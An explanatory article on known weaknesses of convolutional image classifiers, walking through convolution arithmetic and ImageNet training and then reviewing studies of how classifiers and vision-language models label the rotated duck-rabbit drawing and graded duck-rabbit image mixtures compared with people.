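# Known Weaknesses of Convolutional Neural Networks: Ambiguous Images, Texture Bias and Small Perturbations

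## How a convolutional network classifies an image

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model, used mostly for images, that applies small learned filters at every position of its input, in a series of layers. For each photograph, a CNN classifier returns one name from a fixed list, such as "vase" or "leopard". Engineers already used CNNs to recognise written characters in the 1990s. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) dates their wide use to 2012, when a deep CNN beat the best earlier results in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in sorting photographs. CNNs also make mistakes that people do not make. A change in the pixels too small for anyone to notice can replace a correct answer with an absurd one, and CNNs often classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant". For a drawing that people see alternately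 as a duck and a rabbit, a classifier outputs whichever name has the higher score.

### From pixels to feature maps

A digital colour photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, usually running from 0 (none of that colour) to 255. ResNet-50, a CNN from 2015 that many later experiments use, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Its first layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies each of a filter's weights by the number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid called a feature map.

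Take a grey image five pixels square, dark (10) in its three left columns and bright (200) in the other two, and a 3 by 3 filter with −1 down its left side and 1 down its right:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}10&10&10&200&200\\10&10&10&200&200\\10&10&10&200&200\\10&10&10&200&200\\10&10&10&200&200\end{pmatrix}
\;\text{and}\;
\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
\;\text{give}\;
\begin{pmatrix}0&570&570\\0&570&570\\0&570&570\end{pmatrix}
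$$

At the far left, the filter covers only dark pixels, and the sum is 3 × (−10 + 10) = 0. One step to the right, it straddles the boundary, and the sum is 3 × (−10 + 200) = 570. So this filter responds to vertical edges that go from dark to bright. In a modern CNN, training sets these weights. For a colour image, the filter has a 3 by 3 grid for each colour, 27 weights in all. The layer then adds a constant to each sum and, in most CNNs, replaces negative results with zero. Without this replacement or a similar step, a stack of layers could compute only a single weighted sum.

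A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position in the image, so it needs far fewer of them. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters of 7 by 7 over three color channels, or 9,408 weights. A layer of the same size with a separate weight for every pairing of input and output would need about 121 billion. Cohen and Welling (2016) explain in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that little is lost by sharing weights, because what a photograph shows hardly depends on where the object is in the frame, so a filter that is useful in one corner is useful in the others.

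A filter need not stop at every pixel. The distance between its stops is the stride, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width and height of the map. Most CNNs also add a border of zeros, or padding, because a filter cannot go past the edge of its input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an idea of the loss without it: ten layers of 5 by 5 filters shrink a 240 by 240 image to 200 by 200, which removes about 30% of its area. For an input of width *i*, a filter of width *k*, padding *p* and stride *s*, Dumoulin and Visin give the width of the output as

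$$o=\left\lfloor\frac{i+2p-k}{s}\right\rfloor+1,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With *i* = 224, *k* = 7, *p* = 3 and *s* = 2, the first maps of ResNet-50 come out 112 wide. Pooling shrinks them further. It slides a window across the map like a filter, but outputs the largest value in the window (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling) and has no weights to learn. In the design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, describe, max pooling brings the maps from 112 to 56, and later strides bring them to 28, 14 and finally 7, while their number rises from 64 to 2,048.

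The receptive field of a unit (one entry in a feature map) is the part of the photograph that can affect it. It is 3 pixels wide after one layer of 3 by 3 filters, 5 after two layers and 7 after three. Strides make it grow faster, because neighbouring entries in a shrunken map lie several pixels apart in the photograph. Given the layer sizes in He and colleagues' design, the receptive field in ResNet-50 is 35 pixels wide after the first group of blocks and 483 after the last, more than twice the width of the input. The network's structure therefore allows it to relate a head on one side of the picture to a tail on the other, but training may not lead it to do so. One way to find out is to limit the receptive field, as in BagNet-33, which *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) uses as a tool. BagNet-33 is a ResNet-50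 with most of its 3 by 3 filters reduced to 1 by 1, so that no receptive field exceeds 33 by 33 pixels.

### From feature maps to a label

At the end of ResNet-50, average pooling reduces each of the 2,048 maps to one number, its mean over all 49 positions. The last layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of these means, one for each class. Such a sum is a logit, the raw score of a class. Logits can take any value, negative ones included, and the softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

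$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i*, and $p_i$ is the number that people usually read as the network's confidence in that class.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. With two classes, the formula becomes $p_1=1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$. A difference of 0 gives 50/50, 0.4 gives about 60/40, and 2 gives about 88/12. When the difference is close to 0, a slight change in the image can change the predicted class, even though the probabilities barely move. For example, if the difference goes from 0.4 to −0.4, the prediction switches to the other class while the probabilities move only from about 60/40 to 40/60.

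If there are 1,000 classes and one has a logit 2 above the other 999, which are all equal, its probability is less than 1%. It needs a lead of about 6.9 to reach 50%. The probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 100%, whatever the image shows. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these".

### Training on ImageNet

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which with one label per photograph is simply

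$$L=-\ln p_y,$$

with $p_y$ the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. If that probability is 0.88, the loss is 0.13; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident errors cost most. After each small batch of photographs the training program works out, for every weight, in which direction a small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight that way. He and colleagues used batches of 256 and up to 600,000 steps, so each photograph came round about 120 times.

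The photographs came from ImageNet, a large image database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest built on it, which began in 2010. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the 2012 contest set, which has 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation. The makers of the database took nouns from WordNet, a dictionary arranged by meaning, and collected candidate pictures from image searches for those nouns. Crowd workers on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk did much of the labelling, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

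Each training photograph has one label. Cross-entropy sets a target of 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the other 999, even when the photograph also shows an object from one of those classes. The loss keeps falling as $p_y$, the predicted probability of the labeled class, approaches 1, so training rewards ever larger gaps between logits and never an even split.

Two common measures of success are top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs whose label matches the highest-scoring class, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. ResNet-50 reached 77.15% top-1 and 93.29% top-5 accuracy when He and colleagues averaged its scores over ten crops of each validation photograph.

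### Shifts and rotations

Suppose the bright area in the small example starts one column further left. Each row of the feature map then reads 570, 570, 0 instead of 0, 570, 570: the response has moved by one column too. This property is equivariance. In the notation of Cohen and Welling, a mapping Φ is equivariant to a transformation *T* if

$$\Phi(Tx)=T'\,\Phi(x),$$

that is, if transforming the image *x* first gives the same result as computing the features first and then transforming them in a corresponding way *T′*. Invariance is the special case in which *T′* does nothing, so that the output stays the same. Convolution with a stride of 1 is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image border. A classifier should be invariant to them, since a leopard is a leopard on either side of the frame. Dumoulin and Visin credit pooling with invariance to small shifts, though real CNNs,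 with their strides, fall short of it.

Convolution does not guarantee equivariance to rotation. If the small image is rotated by a quarter turn, so that the upper rows are dark and the lower ones bright, the filter misses the edge. It gives 0 everywhere, because left and right are now equal in every row. A CNN can learn a second filter for horizontal edges, and Cohen and Welling show that a full set of rotated copies makes the stack of maps as a whole equivariant to rotation. They also cite Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who found that the 2012 network had learned some equivariance to rotation from training alone. The usual training adds little, however. He et al. varied their photographs by random resizing, cropping, mirroring and colour changes, but not by rotation.

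### The networks in later experiments

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. ResNet-50 has 50 layers with weights. It also has shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to that block's output, which makes such a deep network easier to train.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design choices from newer networks, including larger filters of 7 by 7. Liu, Mao and colleagues began by retraining an ordinary ResNet-50 with a modern recipe that used 300 passes through the data instead of 90 and altered the training images much more heavily. This alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Since the network's design had not changed, differences in accuracy between an old CNN and a new rival may largely reflect how each was trained.

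The vision transformer (ViT) is a rival to the CNN. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a ViT that cuts an image into square patches, 196 of them for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Layers of attention then update every patch with a weighted mixture of all the others, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Distant parts of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer, whereas in a CNN they can do so only in later layers, where the receptive fields are larger. However, a ViT must learn almost all of the spatial relations between patches from data. ViTs trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images, the largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, about level with the best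 CNNs of 2020.

CLIP is a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from captioned images and scores how well a phrase fits an image, so the user supplies the list of possible answers. Its image encoder can be either a CNN or a ViT.

### What counts as a weakness

Researchers generally call it a weakness when a network gives a wrong or unstable answer for an image that people recognize easily. Most tests therefore use human judgment as the standard. A difference between the network's answers and people's can come from the network, its training data, or the way the experimenters compared them.

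Ullman and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest recognisable crop and the next one down, the share of people who were right fell abruptly, by 0.71, while the drop for machine vision systems on the same crops was only 0.14. They concluded that human vision relies on features that the machines lacked. But these crops had been chosen at the point where human recognition fails. When Funke and colleagues used a search program to find the critical crops for BagNet-33, the network's drop was 0.99, even under a stricter definition of the gap than the original study used. BagNet-33 is only one network, and an unusual one, but the result is enough to show that an abrupt collapse is not unique to people.

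In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between what a system can do (competence) and what it does under the conditions of a test (performance). An ImageNet classifier must choose from 1,000 labels, while people can describe a picture as they like, and some of the classifier's odd answers may come from that restriction. Firestone accepts that some gaps between people and machines are deep, and gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same, a task on which Kim and colleagues (2018) had found nine CNNs at or near chance. Later results have weakened that example. Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, gave it 28,000 examples per problem, and got high accuracy, whereas the earlier networks had at most six layers. With only 1,000 examples, same-different problems remained harder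 than spatial ones, but people have a lifetime of visual experience before they take such a test.

A high score can also mislead. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88.39% for people. When the experimenters changed the colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people shown white lines instead of black did as well as before, at 90.52%. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* also warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do.

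## The duck-rabbit drawing and the effect of rotating it

The duck-rabbit is a drawing of a single head that people see either as a duck or as a rabbit facing the opposite way. It is the best-known bistable image, meaning an image with two stable readings that a person sees one at a time. The oldest known version appeared unsigned in *Fliegende Blätter*, a German humour magazine, on 23 October 1892. Its caption was the riddle "Which animals are most like each other?", with the answer "Rabbit and Duck" underneath. Weisstein's *Rabbit-Duck Illusion* lists a printing in the American magazine *Harper's Weekly* four weeks later. The psychologist Joseph Jastrow used the figure in "The Mind's Eye", published in *Popular Science Monthly* in January 1899. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein later made it famous in his *Philosophical Investigations*, using it to distinguish seeing a thing from seeing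 it as something.

### How people see the drawing

When a viewer switches from seeing the duck to seeing the rabbit, the duck's bill becomes the rabbit's ears, and the front of the duck becomes the back of the rabbit. Kihlstrom, Peterson and colleagues (2018), in *Orientation and Experience in the Perception of Form*, distinguish the change in parts from the change in direction and note that people usually report the new parts first.

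When someone keeps looking at the drawing, what they see switches between the duck and the rabbit at unpredictable moments. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews the explanations. The leading one is fatigue: the neural connections that produce one reading tire, and the other reading takes over. Random noise in the brain may also play a part, and so may attention, since people have some control over which reading they see. Researchers disagree about where in the brain the switch happens. Work by Jan Brascamp, Randolph Blake and others challenged the popular view that the fronto-parietal cortex, a higher-level area, determines which reading a person sees (Vanderbilt University, *Interpreting ambiguous visual information is surprisingly low level brain function*, 2015).

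Small changes in the picture or the viewer can favour one animal. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the animal people saw depended on the angle of the drawing (Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2016) and on which part of it they looked at (Hsu and Chen, 2025). Expectation also affects which animal people see. Peter and Susanne Brugger reported in 1993 that people in Switzerland tended to see a rabbit at Easter and a bird in October.

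Kihlstrom and colleagues tested how orientation affects what people see in a silhouette they designed to look like a whale or a kangaroo. They showed it to 2,043 students in America and Australia, each of whom saw it at one of 12 angles. They told the students that the figure could represent more than one thing and gave them five minutes to list what it looked like. Nearly everyone listed the whale or a similar sea animal, whatever the angle. Overall, 43.7% listed the kangaroo or an equivalent land animal, but the share rose to 73% and 74% at the two angles closest to the way kangaroos stand in pictures and zoos. Australians listed it more often than Americans (54% against 31%). Kihlstrom and colleagues attribute both effects to past experience, since people see whales at all angles but kangaroos mostly upright, and Australians have seen more kangaroos.

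People may not be limited to one reading at a time when they see two copies of the drawing. "Simultaneous perception of both interpretations of ambiguous figures", a study by Melinda Jensen and Kyle Mathewson, suggested that vision is more flexible than older experiments had implied (Beckman Institute, 2011). In later work described by the University of Alberta, Mathewson put two identical copies side by side and looked for phrases that help people see one as a duck and the other as a rabbit. "Imagine a duck beside a rabbit" did not work because it doesn't specify which copy is the duck. The title of that study, "Duck Eats Rabbit", is a phrase that gives each copy a role.

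### Max Woolf's test of Google Cloud Vision

On 6 March 2019 Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, reported that Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, had labelled the drawing "rabbit" at one angle and "duck" at another. Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, followed this up within a day. According to Packt Hub (2019), he wrote a program that rotated the drawing, sent each rotated copy to the service and recorded the prediction. The label depended on the angle. He released the results as an animation, along with his code.

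Packt Hub describes the service only as a set of pretrained models that sort images into thousands of categories and does not identify the type of network, so the test is weak evidence about CNNs in particular. But the result is what one would expect of any feedforward classifier, which passes each input through its layers once and retains nothing from earlier inputs. An ordinary CNN such as ResNet-50 is a feedforward classifier.

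The weights of such a classifier are fixed after training, so the same pixels always produce the same feature maps and logits. A network that labels the drawing "rabbit" once will give that label every time it receives the same image. The network has no equivalent of neural fatigue, so its output does not alternate between duck and rabbit as human perception does.

Rotation is different, because it changes the input. As the outline of the bill, or of the ears, tilts, different filters respond to it, and the logits of the two animals rise or fall with the angle θ. If only these two classes are in play, the probabilities depend on the duck's lead, $d(\theta)=z_{\text{duck}}(\theta)-z_{\text{rabbit}}(\theta)$. The answer flips at the angle where *d* = 0, which is where the two score curves cross. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the duck's lead shrinks by 0.2 for each degree of rotation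 and reaches zero at 0°:

| Angle | Lead of "duck" (*d*) | Duck / rabbit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10° | 2.0 | 88% / 12% | duck |
| −2° | 0.4 | 60% / 40% | duck |
| 2° | −0.4 | 40% / 60% | rabbit |
| 10° | −2.0 | 12% / 88% | rabbit |

When the label flips suddenly at 0°, only the label has changed abruptly, not the network's internal response. Experiments with graded mixtures of the two animals can measure the boundary between the two labels more carefully.

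Woolf suspected that the training data explained why the rabbit gained at some angles and the duck at others. Developers often train a network on rotated copies of its images so that it depends less on orientation, and he supposed that Google had done less of this, or that the ducks and rabbits in its training set mostly had the same orientation. This is plausible, because photographs of rabbits usually show the ears pointing up and photographs of ducks show the bill roughly level, so turning the long shape in the drawing upwards makes it more like a typical rabbit. But the whale-kangaroo results show that people rely on an animal's usual orientation in much the same way, which is sensible when a picture has two good readings. Photographs at odd angles are a better test of whether a network depends too much on orientation, because they have a right answer.

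The drawing is also unlike the images most classifiers are trained on. It consists of a few black lines on white, with no fur, feathers, grass or water. Training on ImageNet's photographs does not determine how the logits should behave on a line drawing. Woolf's test did not separate the effect of this unfamiliar style from the effect of the ambiguity. Rotating unambiguous drawings of a duck and of a rabbit in the same style through the same angles would have helped to do so.

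### Is a split score a fault?

Packt Hub reported that Reddit users disagreed about the result. Some took it as a sign that neural networks handle ambiguity badly. Others replied that the artist had drawn both animals, so there was no single correct answer, and one commenter saw the service's ability to find both as a strength.

There is a good argument for the second view. Suppose that a training set contained many copies of the drawing, half of them with the label "duck" and half with "rabbit". If the network gives "duck" the probability *p* and "rabbit" the rest, its average cross-entropy loss on these copies is

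$$-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at *p* = ½. An even split would be exactly what training ought to produce. However, ordinary ImageNet training, with its one label per photograph, never sets such a target, so if a classifier happens to return 50/50 for the duck-rabbit, it has not learned to do so from ambiguous examples.

The critics have a point about the limits of a classifier's scores, which don't show why two labels are tied. A classifier might return 50/50 for three pictures that a person would describe quite differently: the duck-rabbit, where each reading fits the whole drawing; a blurred shape, where there is too little evidence for either animal; and a photograph of a duck next to a rabbit, where both animals are present.

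The classifier's label changes when the drawing is rotated, but this is hard to call a recognition error because neither label is wrong. The classifier has no way to report that a picture is ambiguous. This limitation comes from the fixed list of labels and the training target, and a vision transformer (ViT) with the same list and softmax layer would have it too.

### The same drawing in vision-language models

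A vision-language model that writes text is not limited to a fixed list of labels, so it could output "a drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit". Many such models also process the image with a vision transformer (ViT) instead of a convolutional network. If a ViT-based model's answer still switches between duck and rabbit when the drawing is rotated, convolution is not necessary for the effect.

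In 2024, Panagopoulou and colleagues tested 12 models from six families on 29 bistable images, including several versions of the duck-rabbit. They also made 116 altered copies of each image by changing its brightness, colour tint and rotation. For each image, they gave a model two labels, such as "duck" and "rabbit", and compared the probabilities it assigned to each. In a second test, the models that generate text described the images freely.

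Most of the models clearly preferred one reading, and on the duck-rabbit the average preference was moderately for the duck. Changes in brightness and tint had little effect on most models. Most kept similar preferences even at full tint, which left only a single colour. This suggests that part of the preference came from the words rather than the picture. Two other results support this. Changing the prompt or replacing a label with a synonym could shift the answer considerably, and versions of the model BLIP-2 that had learned from the same images but used different language models had almost opposite preferences on some images.

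Rotation had a much larger effect than colour. The effect was greatest in the three versions of CLIP, all of which use a ViT, although Panagopoulou and colleagues note that CLIP's training had included minor rotations. So training on slightly rotated images, the remedy Woolf had in mind, is not enough by itself to stop a model's interpretation of an ambiguous drawing from changing with the drawing's angle.

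Panagopoulou and colleagues also concluded that the models and people often favour different readings. Their own data on people's first impressions came from only three students, too few to confirm this. A better comparison used eight versions of the drawing that can be seen as a vase or two faces, for which an earlier study had collected answers from 70 people. People favoured the vase in some versions and the faces in others. The models did not follow this pattern and showed no preference for the vase even in the versions where people saw it most often.

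The 2024 study rotated its images in steps of 10 degrees, while Takatsuki and colleagues used steps of one degree. They tested five models of the LLaVA family, which join CLIP's image encoder, a ViT, to a language model. They gave each model the duck-rabbit from *Harper's Weekly* with the instruction to list every animal in the image, began the answer with "I see a", and recorded the probabilities of the next piece of text. With the drawing upright, all five models gave the duck a higher probability than the rabbit. A slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they examined most closely, nearly all of the change occurred within 5 degrees of upright, a range too narrow for 10-degree steps to resolve.

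A red circle near the rabbit's mouth also raised the probability of "rabbit", and one near the duck's beak raised that of "duck", roughly in line with where people look when they see each animal. Hints in the text, such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter", shifted the answer too, but only when the picture supported it, so the models were not just repeating the hint. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints about the first letter raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on ambiguous images, but to no more than 0.05 on pictures that showed only the other animal.

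The duck-rabbit is all over the internet, often with an explanation beside it, so a model trained on web pages may have memorised what people say about it. All tests that use famous images have this problem. Takatsuki and colleagues point to earlier work in which models reported an illusion in pictures that only resembled a well-known one. None of the models they tested identified the duck-rabbit as an illusion when asked for a general description, but this doesn't rule out memorisation. The researchers therefore generated 50 new duck-rabbits, using a method for making pictures that change identity when rotated. Depending on the model, the answer flipped at a measurable angle for 37 to 44 of them, and this range includes four models from outside the LLaVA family. Pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side produced no such flip. Memorising the famous drawing cannot explain this result, though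 another AI model, rather than people, checked that each new picture showed both animals.

The rotation effect therefore does not require convolution. Convolution may still influence it, but nobody in these studies tested this by training a CNN and a ViT on the same images and comparing the angles at which their answers flip.

### Why the models name only one animal

By default, the LLaVA models usually did not report the ambiguity in free text either. Takatsuki and colleagues found the eight most probable continuations of "I see a" and added up the probability of those that named more than one animal. For the new duck-rabbits, near the angle where the two readings balance, this share was only about 10% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the side-by-side pictures it was at least 98%, so the model could list two animals but usually did not do so for the ambiguous image.

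The explanation seems to be the number of objects the model detects. When Takatsuki and colleagues asked for the number of objects, all five models output "1" for the duck-rabbit and "2" for the side-by-side pictures, mostly with probabilities around 0.9. They then inserted small pieces of the internal representation of a side-by-side picture into the processing of an ambiguous one. A few of these pieces raised the probability of both "2" as the count and "and" after the first animal. This is better evidence than the matching answers alone, because the intervention changed both outputs together.

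An image of a raven and a bear fits this account. Its two readings depend on which region is taken as the background, and the two animals are easier to find as separate objects. Three of the five models were less likely to count one object, and these three assigned 43% to 51% of the probability to answers that named both animals.

Takatsuki and colleagues compare the single answer to human perception, in which one reading enters awareness at a time. The comparison needs some care, because people can still mention both animals once they have seen both. Of the 2,043 students who looked at the whale-kangaroo, 887 listed both readings. The students had five minutes and knew that the figure was ambiguous, whereas the models got neither the time nor the hint. When the prompt did mention two animals, some models named both more often. The drawing also contains one head, so a model that lists one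 animal has not miscounted.

The models also do not switch between the duck and rabbit interpretations. Each one encodes a still image once and then writes an answer. A second request may produce a different word, but only because programs often choose words partly at random, so Takatsuki and colleagues do not count this as perceptual switching. They suggest testing newer models that can crop or zoom into an image while working, since these take in new visual evidence over time, as moving eyes do. The five LLaVA models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so larger current systems may behave differently.

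In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) examined whether LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B discards the second reading of an ambiguous image early on or whether its image encoder keeps both until the language model selects one. Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network, to break the image encoder's output down into 65,536 features, only 32 of which can be active for any one image patch. For each reading of a figure, such as the duck, Agate selected 15 features that distinguished clear pictures of it from clear pictures of the other reading. Both groups were active for 50 of the 69 ambiguous images, including all 12 duck-rabbits, even though the model's captions for the duck-rabbits nearly always named a duck.

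The threshold in this test is rather low, however. Agate counted the rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median level on clear pictures of ducks, so up to half of those pictures could pass too. The figure of 50 out of 69, or 72%, should therefore be compared with a rate of up to about 50% for unambiguous pictures. The result for the duck-rabbits is more convincing, since 12 out of 12 would be very unlikely at that rate. But the clear pictures showed ducks and rabbits in ponds and fields, and some of the difference may come from comparing drawings with such scenes. Agate lists tests with randomly chosen features as future work.

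Agate also strengthened the rabbit features artificially, which changed the captions of a third of the duck-rabbits from "duck" to "rabbit" with little loss of fluency. The same treatment failed on drawings that can be seen as either a young or an old woman, where no strength produced a caption that settled on one of them. Agate concludes from this that the choice between readings happens in the language model, after the image encoder. The evidence supports this for the two women but is less clear for the duck-rabbit, because changing the encoder's output did change some captions, and Takatsuki and colleagues found that rotation also works mainly by changing how many patches of the image favour each animal.

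Whether a model appears to choose a reading can depend on how the question is worded. Agate collected 40 captions for each of 83 images, using neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?" For ten of the images, at least 95% of the captions gave neither reading. The model described a wireframe cube that people see from above or from below as "a wireframe drawing of a cube". When Agate asked it to choose between the two readings, the model gave one or the other, and for the cubes it split its answers almost evenly. A test that offers only two answers will therefore make a model look more decided than its own descriptions do. Woolf's test had a similar limit, since a service that returns category labels cannot describe a drawing in neutral terms.

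## Graded mixtures of duck and rabbit judged by people and networks

The rotation tests show where a model's answer flips, but they don't include measurements of people on the same pictures. In *A Framework for Generating Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) tested nineteen people and eight ImageNet classifiers, seven of them CNNs, on a series of generated pictures that runs from duck to rabbit in steps. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" close to the middle of the series, and the classifiers switched somewhat earlier.

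### Making the pictures

The pictures came from Stable Diffusion v1.5, a program that generates an image from a written prompt. It starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, 60 steps in this case. A text embedding steers the process. This is the list of numbers into which CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt. Hu and colleagues encoded "a duck" and "a rabbit" and mixed the two embeddings in the ratio α:

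$$e(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{duck}}+\alpha\,e_{\text{rabbit}}$$

With α = 0 the program receives only the duck embedding, and with α = 1 only the rabbit embedding. For values in between, it draws a new picture from a mixture of the two. Averaging the pixels of two photographs would instead give something like a double exposure.

After a pilot, the team chose five ratios: 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. They combined these with six guidance scales from 2.5 to 15. The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step the program predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and multiplies the difference by the scale. The team used ten starting noises, or seeds, for each combination, which gave 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 pictures.

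The whole figure in Jastrow's drawing can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, but these hybrids may fit neither animal well. The experiment therefore measures where observers put the border between the two categories, not switching between two ways of seeing the whole figure.

### Where "duck" becomes "rabbit"

Twenty people took part, using their own devices, including phones. Each participant saw every picture once, for 500 milliseconds, and then had to answer "duck" or "rabbit", with no option for "both" or "neither" (a two-alternative forced choice). Hu and colleagues excluded one participant whose pattern of answers was unrealistic.

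For each person and guidance scale, this gave five numbers, the share of "rabbit" answers to the ten pictures at each ratio. The team fitted a psychometric function to them, a curve that relates the probability of an answer to the strength of the stimulus:

$$P(\text{rabbit}\mid\alpha)=\lambda+\frac{1-2\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha-\mathrm{PSE})}}$$

The constant λ allows for slips, such as pressing the wrong button for an obvious duck, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. PSE is the point of subjective equality, the mixture at which the observer is equally likely to give either answer. Hu and colleagues define bias as PSE − 0.5. A negative bias means the observer starts to favour "rabbit" while the mixture still contains more duck.

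At a guidance scale of 7.5, people switched from duck to rabbit at a mixture of 0.480 on average, and ResNet-50 switched at 0.419. By the fitted curves, most human answers to a mixture of 0.45 would therefore be "duck", while most of ResNet-50's would be "rabbit". ViT-B/16, the only vision transformer tested, also switched earlier than people, at 0.455, so the shift is not confined to convolutional networks.

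The gap is narrow. The nearest mixtures tested were 0.4 and 0.5, and at each one the human and ResNet-50 curves are on the same side of 50%. So at this guidance scale, people and ResNet-50 give the same majority answer to all five mixtures, though they differ in how often they answer "rabbit" to a given mixture.

However, every classifier crossed earlier than people at every guidance scale. Averaged over the six scales, people crossed 0.018 below the midpoint, ViT-B/16 crossed 0.060 below, and the seven CNNs crossed between 0.072 and 0.091 below. CORnet-S, a CNN modelled on the visual areas of the brain, was no closer to people than the others.

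Seven of the eight classifiers also switched between duck and rabbit more sharply than people, with a steeper curve at the crossing point at every guidance scale. AlexNet's curve was less steep than people's at three of the six scales. Only this ordering is usable, because 43 of the 54 steepness estimates that Hu and colleagues print for people and classifiers lie outside their own confidence intervals. The estimates, the intervals or both are probably wrong. The midpoints of the intervals also rank those seven networks as steeper than people. People and all eight classifiers had their most gradual transitions at the lowest guidance scale, which suggests that weak guidance makes the two animals less distinct in the pictures themselves.

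### Elephants and rabbits

Hu and colleagues ran the experiment again with mixtures of "an elephant" and "a rabbit", twenty new participants and the same classifiers. These are the crossing points from both experiments at a guidance scale of 7.5, where a value below 0.5 means an early switch to "rabbit":

| Observer | Duck to rabbit | Elephant to rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 0.501 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | 0.464 |
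| DenseNet-121 | 0.433 | 0.473 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.432 | 0.461 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 0.523 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.402 | 0.495 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 0.487 |

The bias depends on the pair of animals. ResNet-50's average shift over the six guidance scales fell from 0.075 with ducks to about 0.01 with elephants, and AlexNet's changed sign, favouring "elephant" at all six scales. A fixed preference for "rabbit" should have appeared in both experiments at about the same size.

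The ranking of architectures in the first experiment also did not hold in the second. ViT-B/16 had the smallest average shift of the eight classifiers with ducks and the largest with elephants. It was the only transformer tested, so neither result is strong evidence about transformers in general. The difference in sharpness between classifiers and people also weakened, and at a guidance scale of 15, five of the eight classifiers changed over from one animal to the other more gradually than people did.

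### Turning 1,000 scores into two answers

A person in this experiment gives one of two answers, whereas an ImageNet classifier gives 1,000 probabilities. Researchers have used several rules to convert such probabilities into an answer that can be compared with a person's. Earlier experiments asked people to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as "dog" or "boat", because few people can name a hundred dog breeds. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) took the most probable label belonging to any of the 16 categories and counted its category as the network's answer. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) added up the probabilities of all labels in each category, and *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) averaged them.

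Hu and colleagues chose the average. They counted two labels as ducks ("drake" and "red-breasted merganser") and three as rabbits ("wood rabbit", "hare" and "Angora"), and calculated

$$P(\text{rabbit})=\frac{r}{r+d},$$

where *r* is the mean probability of the three rabbit labels and *d* that of the two duck labels. The choice matters for close cases. Suppose that a network gives the duck labels 0.28 and 0.02, and the rabbit labels 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10. The most probable label is a duck. The sums are 0.30 for duck and 0.36 for rabbit, so adding favours the rabbit, with 55%. The means are 0.15 and 0.12, so averaging favours the duck, and P(rabbit) is 44%.

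*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* justifies averaging on the grounds that it corresponds to assuming, before the network sees a picture, that all categories are equally likely, however many labels each has. That assumption suits a two-way choice. Averaging also rules out the possibility that the shift arises because rabbits have three labels and ducks only two. It lowers the odds of "rabbit" by a third compared with adding, so adding would have made the classifiers' lean towards rabbits larger.

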